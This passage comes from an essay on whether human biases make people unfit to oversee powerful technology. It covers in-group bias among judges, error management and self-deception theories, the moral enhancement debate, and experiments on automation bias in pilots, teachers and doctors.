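| Kenya, criminal appeals | At random, under certain conditions | Criminal appeals | 3 to 5 points better |
| India, criminal trials | By fixed rules, with judges rotating | Over 5 million, 2010–2018 | None, or at most 0.6 points better |
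| One US state, juvenile courts | At random | All cases, 1996–2012 | Harsher: more custody, longer sentences |

One explanation is that open conflict brings group identity to mind, which fits the link with terrorism in Israel and with riots in Uttar Pradesh. But Ash and colleagues also looked at cases much like the Israeli disputes, where the victim and the defendant had different religions and the judge shared a religion with only one of them. They found no significant bias there either. A conflict between the two people in court doesn't seem to be enough to cause bias without violence outside the court.

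Professional rules might keep judges impartial, and Ash and colleagues take their result as a sign that such rules work in India. But rules can't be the whole explanation, because Israeli judges favoured their own group despite a strong norm against discrimination. Personal gain may also matter. An Indian judge gains nothing when a stranger of the same religion goes free, and may feel closer to an educated colleague of another faith than to a poor defendant. Researchers have found favouritism in other Indian settings where people have more to gain. Loan officers offered more credit to clients who shared their surname, and vote counts shifted towards minorities at polling stations with a randomly assigned minority official.

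Publication bias also exaggerates the contrast. Ash and colleagues collected nine earlier studies of judges and juries with similar designs, and found that many of the results were only just statistically significant. They estimate that a study with a positive but non-significant result was only 3% as likely to be published as one with a significant positive result. Correcting for this cuts the average bias from 0.24 standard deviations to about 0.05. In a court that acquits 18% of defendants, that is a fall from about 9 percentage points to about 2. Nine studies are few for such a calculation, and Ash and colleagues don't conclude that the published results are wrong. Several of the studies come from places where one would expect high bias.

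### Excusing one's own side

In-group bias could weaken control of a powerful technology by leading overseers to excuse its misuse. Suppose a government buys a phone-tracking system to find kidnappers, and a minister asks to use it on opposition candidates. If the official who has to approve each search belongs to the minister's party, he may be less willing to refuse.

Allocation games are weak evidence about official decisions. They suggest that an official might give a fellow party member slightly more money, at no risk to himself, but nobody in those games has to judge a wrong or defy a superior. A 2007 experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno is more relevant because it asked people to judge a wrong. They watched someone give himself an easy task and leave a tedious one for the next person, and they thought this fairer when he was in their own group, although the groups were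 as arbitrary as Tajfel's. But the wrong was small, and judging it had no consequences for them.

The court studies are better evidence, because judges rule on real wrongdoing and are accountable for their rulings. They don't support a general claim that officials excuse members of their own group, since the American juvenile judges were harder on theirs. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes punish a member who disgraces the group more severely than an outsider. An official who is proud of his party might refuse the minister for disgracing it.

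All of these court studies rely on the fact that nobody picks the judge, but a minister who wants to misuse a tracking system can often choose who approves the searches, and will look for someone loyal. The average official's bias then matters less than how much officials vary and whether the minister can tell which of them will go along. If Yoresh and Zou are even half right about how much Indian judges vary, a prosecutor who could choose among them would get quite different verdicts from those reached when fixed rules assign the judge. India's Supreme Court has condemned attempts to choose one's judge, saying the practice "must be crushed with a heavy hand".

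### Failing to agree with rivals

Group loyalty might also stop rivals from agreeing on limits that would make both safer. Romano and colleagues suggest that favouring compatriots may be an obstacle to global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it contributed. A limit on a dangerous weapon partly resembles their game, because each side may gain by cheating but both lose if both cheat.

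How much the bias would matter depends on which explanation of it is right. If people cooperate less with foreigners because they expect less in return, anything that makes the rival's behaviour more certain should help. Imagine that a government gains 4 from a limit that both sides keep, and loses 6 if it keeps the limit while the rival secretly breaks it. With *p* as the chance that the rival is honest, keeping the limit is worthwhile if

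4*p* > 6(1 − *p*)

so *p* has to be above 60%. If inspectors would expose cheating early enough to cut the loss to 1, *p* only has to be above 20%. A negotiator whose bias lowers her estimate of the rival's honesty from 65% to 55% would reject the limit without inspections and accept it with them.

Inspections would help much less if an official wants what the boys in Tajfel's experiments wanted, which was for their own group to come out ahead. Someone who would rather their own side got 7 and the other side 1 than 19 and 25 will reject an agreement that leaves the rival ahead, even if the rival is certain to keep it. With weapons, though, that preference isn't necessarily a bias. The boys gained nothing from being ahead, but a country that falls behind a hostile neighbour may be in danger.

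The games also leave out most of what governments do when they negotiate. The players are strangers with small sums at stake. They can't bargain over terms, consult experts or send inspectors, and none of them has to face voters who think the agreement gives too much away. Some of these differences make agreement easier for governments and others make it harder, so the 0.32 from the meta-analysis can't be turned into a probability that a treaty will fail. Mistrust between groups has not always prevented agreement. In 1987, after four decades of hostility, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check that they had.

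## Did evolution produce these biases, and does that make people unfit to control powerful technology?

An evolutionary mismatch is a trait that helped our ancestors but does harm now. One possible example is a negotiator who distrusts a rival state much as her ancestors distrusted strangers, when trusting the wrong one could get them killed. Some critics of human oversight think that rationalisation, motivated reasoning and in-group bias are all mismatches, and that people are therefore unfit to control nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Whether that follows depends partly on what the biases were for, and researchers disagree about this.

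### Better a false alarm than a miss

In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue that when one kind of mistake was regularly more harmful than the other, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful mistake. This is called error management theory. For example, a person who jumps back from a stick that looks like a snake wastes a little energy, but a person who steps on a snake may die.

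Let *p* be the probability that the thing is a snake, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Jumping back costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and standing still costs *pM*. She should jump if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a snake is 99 times as harmful as jumping at a stick, a person's threshold for jumping should be a 1% chance of a snake. She may then jump at as many as 99 sticks for every snake and still do better than if she had waited for stronger evidence.

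Haselton and Nettle cite experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, in which listeners judged approaching sounds to be closer than receding sounds at the same distance. They also cite studies in which people saw pictures, some of them followed by electric shocks. People overestimated how often shocks had followed pictures of snakes or spiders, but not pictures of flowers or damaged electrical outlets. An outlet is far more likely than a snake or spider to give someone a shock, but early humans never encountered outlets.

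The theory may also explain some in-group bias. Failing to notice that an outsider was hostile could be fatal, while wrongly suspecting him did little harm. Wrongly suspecting a member of one's own group, however, could start a damaging quarrel. If this is right, signs of danger should strengthen the belief that outsiders are violent more than they strengthen other negative beliefs about outsiders. In experiments that Haselton and Nettle describe, darkness strengthened ethnic stereotypes about violence but had little effect on stereotypes about laziness or ignorance.

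McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that the argument explains cautious actions but not false beliefs. The woman in the grass can correctly believe that there is a 2% chance of a snake and still jump, because 2% is above her threshold. Similarly, a listener would do best to estimate an object's arrival time accurately and then get ready early. Error management can explain a false belief only if something kept natural selection from producing accurate ones. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, suggest that a simple bias may have been faster, less demanding on the brain, or easier to evolve than exact calculation.

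It's hard to test whether people's beliefs are biased or only their actions. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment in which people predicted whether the next event in a series would be a hit or a miss, and earned the same amount for every correct answer. They tended to predict streaks, although the series was as random as coin tosses. But in a random series every way of guessing earns the same on average, so people with accurate beliefs could have made the same guesses. A better test would make predicting streaks cost money.

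The theory would be weakened if people regularly leaned towards the mistake that did their ancestors more harm. But nobody can now measure how harmful each mistake was, so a researcher can often assume whatever levels of harm fit a bias already found. Johnson and colleagues think that most if not all psychological biases fit the theory, which makes it harder to refute. Its best support comes from specific predictions, such as the one about darkness.

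Overseers face different costs from people in long grass. The costs in this table are invented, but they show how much the threshold can move:

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump back from a possible snake | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Halt a chemical process after an odd reading | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Launch missiles in reply to a warning | 99 | 1 | 99% |

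A tendency to act on slight evidence would help the chemical plant operator but would be disastrous in the missile officer, so the same inherited bias can make someone a better overseer in one job and a worse one in another. If McKay and Efferson are right and the officer's beliefs are accurate, she only has to learn that the consequences of each error have changed. If she is too quick to believe that missiles are coming, knowing those consequences won't by itself correct her estimate.

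### Believing one's own story

Error management doesn't obviously explain why a bank manager would come to believe in a bad loan, since that mistake can be expensive. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who believes her own false story avoids the risk of giving herself away and the effort of keeping the story separate from the truth.

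*Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested whether people become more confident when they expect to persuade others. Participants took an intelligence test, and half were then told that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Before any persuading began, the researchers privately measured each person's confidence. They asked what chance of winning a prize would be as attractive as a bet that paid the same prize if the person had scored in the top two of their group. Exaggerating would lower participants' expected winnings, so they had a reason to be honest. Those who expected to persuade others were more confident. *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* (van der Weele and Schwardmann) adds that higher confidence made people more persuasive.

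Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same two effects and a possible mechanism. When participants could look for information about their own performance, those who expected to persuade others searched in ways more likely to turn up good news.

Even experienced debaters can persuade themselves of the side they argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions that assign speakers a side at random. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after debaters had heard the other side for an hour and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

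The experiments would have counted against the theory if private beliefs had stayed accurate when accuracy paid, or if confident people had persuaded nobody. Neither happened. But the experiments don't show that natural selection is responsible, because people might learn from experience that confidence is convincing, and a theory based on learning would predict much the same results.

Whether evolution produced these biases may not matter much for oversight. A safety tester who has to present her company's product to regulators may, like the debaters, come to believe her own case. Her belief helps the company only while nobody can check it, because sincerely persuading a regulator doesn't make the product safer.

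### Reasoning as a tool for argument

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber went further in 2011, arguing, in Cushman's summary, that reasoning itself evolved mainly to change other people's minds and that rationalisation is a way of winning arguments. On this account, a person who finds reasons only for her own side is doing what a lawyer does rather than reasoning badly, and other people are supposed to find the faults.

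The theory predicts that people will examine other people's arguments more critically than their own. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and members of the Swedish choice-blindness group tested this in 2016. Participants solved logic problems and wrote down their reasons. The researchers later showed them some of their own arguments but presented them as another participant's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it had supported a wrong answer. So the participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but had not examined their own carefully when they wrote them.

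Mercier and Sperber's theory would be less plausible if people judged their own arguments as strictly as other people's, or if discussion did not help them find right answers. Discussion helps a great deal on some logic puzzles. Mercier and Sperber have more difficulty explaining why people also reason well alone, for instance when they plan a journey or look for the fault in an engine. They can call this a useful by-product, but an ability that solves practical problems so often may well have evolved partly to solve them.

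If the theory is right, an overseer reasons worst when she examines her own decision alone. She could still reason well enough to examine someone else's.

### What a rationalisation might teach

Cushman thinks these social theories explain part of rationalisation, but not why people would change their own beliefs even with nobody to persuade. On the face of it, doing so should make their decisions worse. Suppose that you want cookies, believe they are in the kitchen, and walk into the living room by mistake. If you rationalised this, you would falsely conclude that you didn't want cookies after all, or that they must be in the living room.

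Rationalisation can be useful because people's actions don't come only from good reasoning or from mistakes. Cushman points out that people also act from instincts, habits and social norms. These don't work by weighing up beliefs and desires, but natural selection, personal experience and the experience of earlier generations have shaped them, so the actions they produce are often sensible. A person who asks what would have made such an action reasonable, and then adopts the answer, can learn something she didn't know.

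Someone who has never heard that snakes can be venomous may still recoil from one by instinct. She may then conclude that snakes are dangerous and that she recoiled for that reason. Her explanation is false, because she acted on instinct, but her belief about snakes is true and she can use it later, for example when she decides where to camp. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. To be useful, it has to fit what she already knows, because many false beliefs about snakes could also explain why she recoiled.

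His example of a norm is a Fijian taboo against pregnant and nursing women eating certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic and especially risky for a fetus or an infant. Women generally follow the taboo because others do, without knowing exactly what the danger is. A woman who rationalises her avoidance may conclude that the seafood is dangerous, and then work out that she shouldn't give it to a baby or to someone who is ill.

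Habits are harder to explain this way, because the experiences that trained a habit should also have informed the person's beliefs. Cushman answers that people can forget facts, or never notice them, and still keep the habit. For example, most people have distrusted someone without remembering why.

A made-up case shows how much an unreasoned action can be worth as evidence. A plant operator finds that her hand has gone to the shut-off valve. With readings like these, there is a fault 20% of the time. From long practice, she reaches for the valve in 80% of faults and 10% of false alarms. The chance that there is a fault, given that she reached, is

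(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

She would be right to take her own movement seriously, even if she invented her reason for it. But suppose the plant installs new equipment, and she then reaches for the valve equally often whether or not there is a fault. Her movement is now no evidence either way, and the chance is still 20%, though it may feel just as convincing. Cushman's argument therefore supports overseers only where their habits formed under conditions like the present ones. A radiologist who habitually approves scans quickly because the software is nearly always right will draw the wrong conclusion from her own approval of the rare scan where the software is wrong.

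Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, doubt that rationalisation helps people by making their beliefs more accurate. Suppose a man walks his dog along the road instead of the river, partly from instinct, and decides that he must be afraid of the river path. The next day he has both the instinct and the fear, so his reluctance is stronger than the fear alone would explain. He rationalises again and concludes that the path is even more dangerous. Eventually the river terrifies him, although nothing has happened there.

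A careful reasoner would avoid this by noticing that the second walk came from the same instinct as the first and gave him no new information. But Cushman is describing people who don't know why they acted, so they can't notice that.

Stanford and colleagues also cite experiments in which moral judgement distorted beliefs about facts. In one, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were identical. In another, arguments about whether the death penalty was morally right changed people's opinions on whether it deterred crime. These beliefs became more consistent with people's values but not more accurate. Stanford and colleagues suggest that consistency is the real benefit, because others prefer to cooperate with someone whose behaviour they can predict. An overseer with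 this tendency would be predictable to her colleagues, but she would also stand by earlier verdicts that were wrong.

Other commentators complained that Cushman gives little evidence that the benefits occur. Researchers could test whether people who rationalise more make better plans later, and whether preventing them from rationalising makes their plans worse, as should happen if he is right. The commentators also noted that repeatedly going over one's past actions is associated with depression and anxiety, so more rationalisation must stop helping at some point. Cushman claims only that rationalisation helps on average, and accepts that it can fail in particular cases. His account shows that rationalisation could have evolved for a good purpose, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

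### Village morals and global weapons

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case that evolution has left people unfit for their own technology, in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. Savulescu and Persson, in *Moral Enhancement*, an article drawn from the book, argue roughly as follows:

1. Harming is easier than helping. It is easier to kill than to save a life, and easier to injure than to cure.
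2. Technology has increased both powers, but it has increased the power to harm more. People can now destroy all higher life on the planet.
3. Human moral dispositions developed in groups of no more than about 150, and suited life there. People care most about the near future and about those who are close or similar to them, can sympathise with only a few individuals, and feel less responsible for harm they cause as part of a large group.
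4. These dispositions have hardly changed, so people lack the motivation to make the sacrifices that preventing climate change and war requires.
5. Moral education has had only modest success over thousands of years, and democracy won't fill the gap because voters share the same dispositions.

They conclude that researchers should look for biomedical ways to improve people's moral motivation, such as drugs or genetic changes, and use them alongside education.

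Savulescu and Persson's point about democracy reverses a well-known defence of voting. If each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51% chance of choosing the better of two policies, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. The calculation is correct, but they have to show that voters are below 50% on the policies that matter. Voters' greater concern for the near future makes this plausible for climate policy, but less so for nuclear war, which could kill the voters themselves as soon as next week.

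History offers some evidence against the fourth premise. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though most of the people who would benefit were strangers or not yet born. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the agreement. Persson and Savulescu could reply that neither effort cost ordinary voters much, since vaccines were cheap and industry soon found substitutes for the chemicals. Cutting fossil fuel use requires larger sacrifices. On that reading, people will cooperate despite their limited concern for strangers, but that limited concern restricts how much they will give up to do so.

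The argument also applies more to misuse than to mistakes, because it concerns what people care about. A radiologist who gives no thought to future generations may still be excellent at catching a missed tumour. The argument is strongest where people accept a harm because it falls on others, as when one generation leaves its waste to the next.

### When people care but misjudge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, reached a similarly gloomy view in a 2008 chapter on how cognitive biases affect judgements of global risks, without assuming that people are selfish or short-sighted. People judge how likely a disaster is partly by how easily they can remember one, and nobody has experienced one that ended humanity. They also tend to find a detailed story more probable than a bare claim, though adding details cannot make a claim more probable. In a 1982 experiment by Amos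 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States as more likely than the break alone.

Yudkowsky also discusses scope neglect, in which people's concern hardly grows with the size of a problem. In one survey, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

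This last finding could support either argument, since people may fail to grasp the larger number or may grasp it and not care. The two problems would need different solutions. If a minister thinks a laboratory leak has a one-in-a-million chance, when the real chance is one in a thousand, making him more altruistic won't be enough to get him to order better safeguards. Better statistics won't persuade a minister who already knows the real chance but doesn't care because he thinks the victims will be foreigners.

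Yudkowsky's version has the advantage of not depending on where the biases came from, but its experiments, like much laboratory evidence, may not carry over to governments. The forecasters in the Polish experiment were at least professionals. But different groups judged the two scenarios, so no forecaster compared them and still chose the impossible ordering. A ministry that compared its own forecasts could catch that mistake.

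### Does "evolved" mean "fixed"?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept that morality evolved in competing groups, but deny that this makes people permanently narrow-minded. They compare moral development to that of a species of water flea that grows armour only if it detects chemical traces of a predator while it is developing. They argue that people become hostile to outsiders when they grow up with signs of threat such as violence, disease or scarcity, and become more inclusive when those signs are absent. As examples of greater inclusiveness, they cite the abolition of slavery and the spread of human rights. On this view, making people safe and prosperous may improve their morals more than a drug could.

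The court studies partly fit this comparison. Israeli judges showed more bias where there had been more terrorism, and riots early in an Indian judge's career had an effect that later riots did not. Haselton and Nettle describe another bias that depends on circumstances. First-year business students were more likely than second-years to think that someone who hadn't returned their phone call didn't want to speak to them, especially when they imagined that person as a second-year. Newcomers have more to fear from rejection, and the suspicion had apparently faded a year later.

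Buchanan and Powell also argue that a trait's history is irrelevant once we know how the trait works now. They say present causes "screen off" the evolutionary ones (quoted in Fabiano 2020, *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*). A surgeon needs to know where the blood flows in a heart, not how the heart evolved. Fabiano replies that history can still show what would happen under other conditions. For example, a feature of the immune system that looks useless today might protect against a germ that could return. Buchanan and Powell are right in principle, since a complete account of how a trait works would include how it responds under those other conditions. But nobody has such an account of moral psychology, so Fabiano is right that its history can give useful clues.

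Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*, reply that the water flea example explains only part of the problem. People care more about next week than about the year 2060, even though they don't feel threatened by their future selves. They also respond more to one visible victim than to a million statistical ones, and feel less responsible for what they allow than for what they do. Favouritism towards relatives flourished even in royal palaces, where food was plentiful. Power and status are always scarce, so families still have reason to compete when they have enough to eat.

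They also distrust the evidence of progress, because people can fall far short of official principles. European Union law requires member states to pay full regard to the welfare of animals, yet farms in the Union raise and kill billions of them for food. Only a few rich countries have met the United Nations' target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Persson and Savulescu also warn that scarcity could undo the progress that prosperity has brought, citing Nazi Germany and the former Yugoslavia.

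Fabiano adds that the old methods of moral progress can be slow and bloody. Ending American slavery took a civil war. With some technologies a single rogue state could do enormous damage, so it may not be enough for most societies to become more peaceful. But a biomedical treatment would have the same problem, because a rogue state's rulers could refuse to take it.

The dispute is partly about the meaning of "hard-wired". Persson and Savulescu define hard-wired traits as genetically based ones that appear in normal social conditions. A trait can meet that definition and still change when those conditions change. They also say such traits resist rational argument, and evidence supports this for some biases. Haselton and Nettle report that fear of snakes is hard to extinguish and that people easily reacquire it.

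Even where people can't change a feeling, they can often change what it leads to. A mother will always care more about her own child than about the rest of the class, so schools don't let her mark the exam. People find it hard to save for old age, but in a 2001 study of one American company, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that automatically enrolling new employees in the pension plan raised participation from 49% to 86%. Automatic enrollment did this without making the employees more far-sighted. Persson and Savulescu's best answer is that somebody has to want such arrangements. An employer could impose the pension plan, but in a democracy voters would have to elect politicians who propose the equivalent for climate change.

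### Biases that come and go

Cultures differ in how strongly people show some biases, such as the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining someone's behaviour by their character more than the evidence justifies. An accident investigator makes this error if he blames the operator's carelessness when the control panel was confusing. Haselton and Nettle report that people in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group, take more account of circumstances than people in individualist ones. But when researchers separated explanations based on character from those based on circumstances, both groups relied on character to the same degree. The tendency to explain behaviour by character may have evolved, while culture teaches people to consider circumstances as well.

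Similar results across cultures wouldn't prove that a bias evolved. People in all 42 nations in Romano and colleagues' experiment favoured their compatriots, but all 42 also have flags, borders and national news, which could encourage that preference. Differences between cultures wouldn't prove that a bias didn't evolve, either, since human languages vary even though the ability to speak is inherited. Such differences do show that a bias need not be as strong everywhere as it is in one society.

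The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a different objection, that many supposed biases are sensible shortcuts that experimenters have tested in the wrong conditions. Psychologists call a shortcut ecologically rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, mention him among the researchers who think that some documented irrationalities come from unsuitable experiments. They also note a separate complaint, that psychologists have often measured people against the wrong standard.

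One of Gigerenzer's main examples is medical testing. Suppose that 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, but the same facts are much clearer as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So about 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%.

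In a 1995 study by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, people reasoned correctly about problems like this 16% of the time when they saw percentages and 46% of the time when they saw counts. Gigerenzer's explanation is that human ancestors experienced events one at a time and could count them, but never saw percentages.

This explanation also relies on evolutionary mismatch, but its conclusion is more hopeful than Persson and Savulescu's because a hospital can rewrite a report much more easily than anyone can change human nature. But even when people saw counts, they got the problem wrong more often than right. A clearer report also does little to help an overseer who would rather not find the error. The numerate Americans in Stagnaro and colleagues' survey understood the tables better than others did, but they still did better when the answer suited their politics.

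### Who would choose the cure?

If people are morally unfit, trusting them to redesign human morality is odd. Andersson presents this as a dilemma in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. Some institution would have to decide which traits to strengthen and in whom. If its members have the usual moral defects, its decisions will be flawed too. If they don't, people can be good enough without moral enhancement, so it is unnecessary.

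Savulescu and Persson accept that people in their present state would have to develop and apply the techniques, and that this is risky, but they think the situation is desperate enough to justify the research. A reader who commented on Andersson's article gave a better answer, that people can be fallible without being bad. They might make good moral decisions most of the time but occasionally fail catastrophically. Such people could use their usual good judgement to prepare for the occasions when it fails, as someone who drinks too much at parties can hand over the car keys beforehand. The commenter added that Andersson's dilemma would also rule out moral education, since flawed adults run the schools.

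That answer works best if the people who choose the cure want what everyone else wants. Another commenter noted that "moral" means different things to different people, and that an employer or a government might look for loyalty. If a drug made officials more conscientious about doing their duty, and the minister with the phone-tracking system decided what their duty was, the drug could make them less likely to refuse him.

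In their 2017 paper, Persson and Savulescu did not expect existing drugs such as oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have linked to trust, to make people care more equally about strangers and their own families. They agreed that strengthening altruism alone could lead to worse decisions, because people might become more devoted to those they already favour. They also weren't confident that anyone would find a safe and effective treatment to improve people's moral dispositions in the foreseeable future. So whoever controls dangerous technology in the coming years will probably have much the same moral dispositions as people do now.

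## How well do people catch the errors of automated systems?

People with ordinary biases already check the work of machines routinely. Researchers can measure how well they do it by giving them a system with known faults. Of the failures in these studies, researchers most often discuss automation bias, which is over-reliance on machines and is named in the EU's AI Act.

Automation bias takes two forms. People may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software didn't mark. They may also follow wrong advice, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy-looking tissue because the software marked it.

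The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, relying on a system less than its accuracy warrants. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgments. If the same shadow on an image can lead both the radiologist and the AI to the same error, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgments.

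### From radar screens to cockpits

People had trouble watching for rare events before AI existed. After wartime reports that radar operators were missing submarines, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. He reported in 1948 that they missed about one signal in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Automation bias can't explain these misses, because the participants had no automated aid to rely on.

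In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked students to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automated system that was supposed to correct engine faults. The students caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Students who only had to watch the engines did well in both cases.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the two forms of automation bias separately in students doing a simulated flight task. Those with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while those without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

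Professional pilots did no better in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. When the pilots received a false warning of an engine fire, they all shut down the engine, although their other instruments looked normal. Many later remembered seeing further signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. A pilot who gives those signs as her reason for shutting down the engine is confabulating, much like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected.

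The strength of automation bias depends on the task, the interface and what people have to justify. In a further experiment, Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both kinds. Having to justify other things, such as their speed, didn't have this effect.

Concern about people's reliance on machines has since spread well beyond aviation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on, includes risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI.

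### Teachers and an unfair mark

It's hard to tell from the cockpit studies whether people defer to machines in particular or would defer to anyone's advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by varying only the stated source of a mark. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had marked it. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8, and others saw one, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

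| The mark of 5 was | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 marks divided by the average distance from the fair mark under the "colleague" label. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. They also write that teachers were "less likely" to correct the AI, but they measured how far teachers' marks were from the fair one, not how many teachers made a correction. A difference of 0.30 could mean that one teacher in ten left the mark at 5 instead of raising it to 8, or that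 every teacher gave about a third of a mark less.

Perhaps more strikingly, teachers who thought a colleague had given the original mark, which was three points too low, still ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark. Most of the failure to correct the harsh mark therefore had nothing to do with AI. Some of it may not have been failure, because a teacher could reasonably think that the one wrong answer mattered more than the others. But even when the researchers allowed the fair mark to vary by a point, teachers who thought AI had given the original mark ended up further from the fair mark than those who thought a colleague had.

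Goulas and colleagues suggest that the label mattered because a strict AI seems competent, so teachers let its mark stand. That fits poorly with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI below a human colleague in ability whether the mark was harsh or lenient. However, the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been partly justifying what they had already done. On average, they were also slightly unwilling to let an AI grade pupils. People can evidently distrust machines in general and still defer to one in a particular case.

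The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and close to zero among older and less confident teachers. Goulas and colleagues warn that these group comparisons are uncertain, but the results do not support the idea that people who know technology well will be better at correcting it.

### Doctors and a failing machine

The teachers judged a single mark, but overseers usually work with the same system for months, and it may get worse over that time. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice. Forty-eight participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited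 its advice to be correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They would have scored about 50% by guessing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed.

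Participants trusted the AI too much when it performed badly, but the same people trusted it too little in the first block, when it was right about nine of the ten sounds. They would have scored 90% by always agreeing with it, but they scored 81%, so they must have overruled between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

Half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's advice. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing and expect it to stop people from adopting a machine's answer without thinking. In the last block, participants who saw the advice first scored 65%, while those who had to answer first scored 52%. Their initial answers had stayed about as accurate as before, even with the mismatched pictures, so they must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

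This is not enough evidence to conclude that judging first does harm. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the 13-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points, although the overall pattern across the four blocks was statistically significant. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw an AI's opinion first averaged 85% and those who gave their own opinion first averaged 82%, but the difference was not significant. The AI alone scored 90%.

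Was it unreasonable for the participants to follow the failing AI? Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and they had the researchers' word that the AI was 96% accurate. Suppose a doctor knows that she classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly. If she and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, and if their errors are independent the chance that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%

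A doctor who disagrees with such an accurate system should usually defer to it, but she should also expect to disagree on only about 22% of sounds. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, she would disagree on about 80%. If she kept count, she should have become suspicious well before the end, even without feedback. Sensible reliance can therefore explain why participants followed the AI at first, but not why so few noticed the change.

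Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants may have doubted themselves rather than the AI. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the AI did, although their answers were no less accurate than before.

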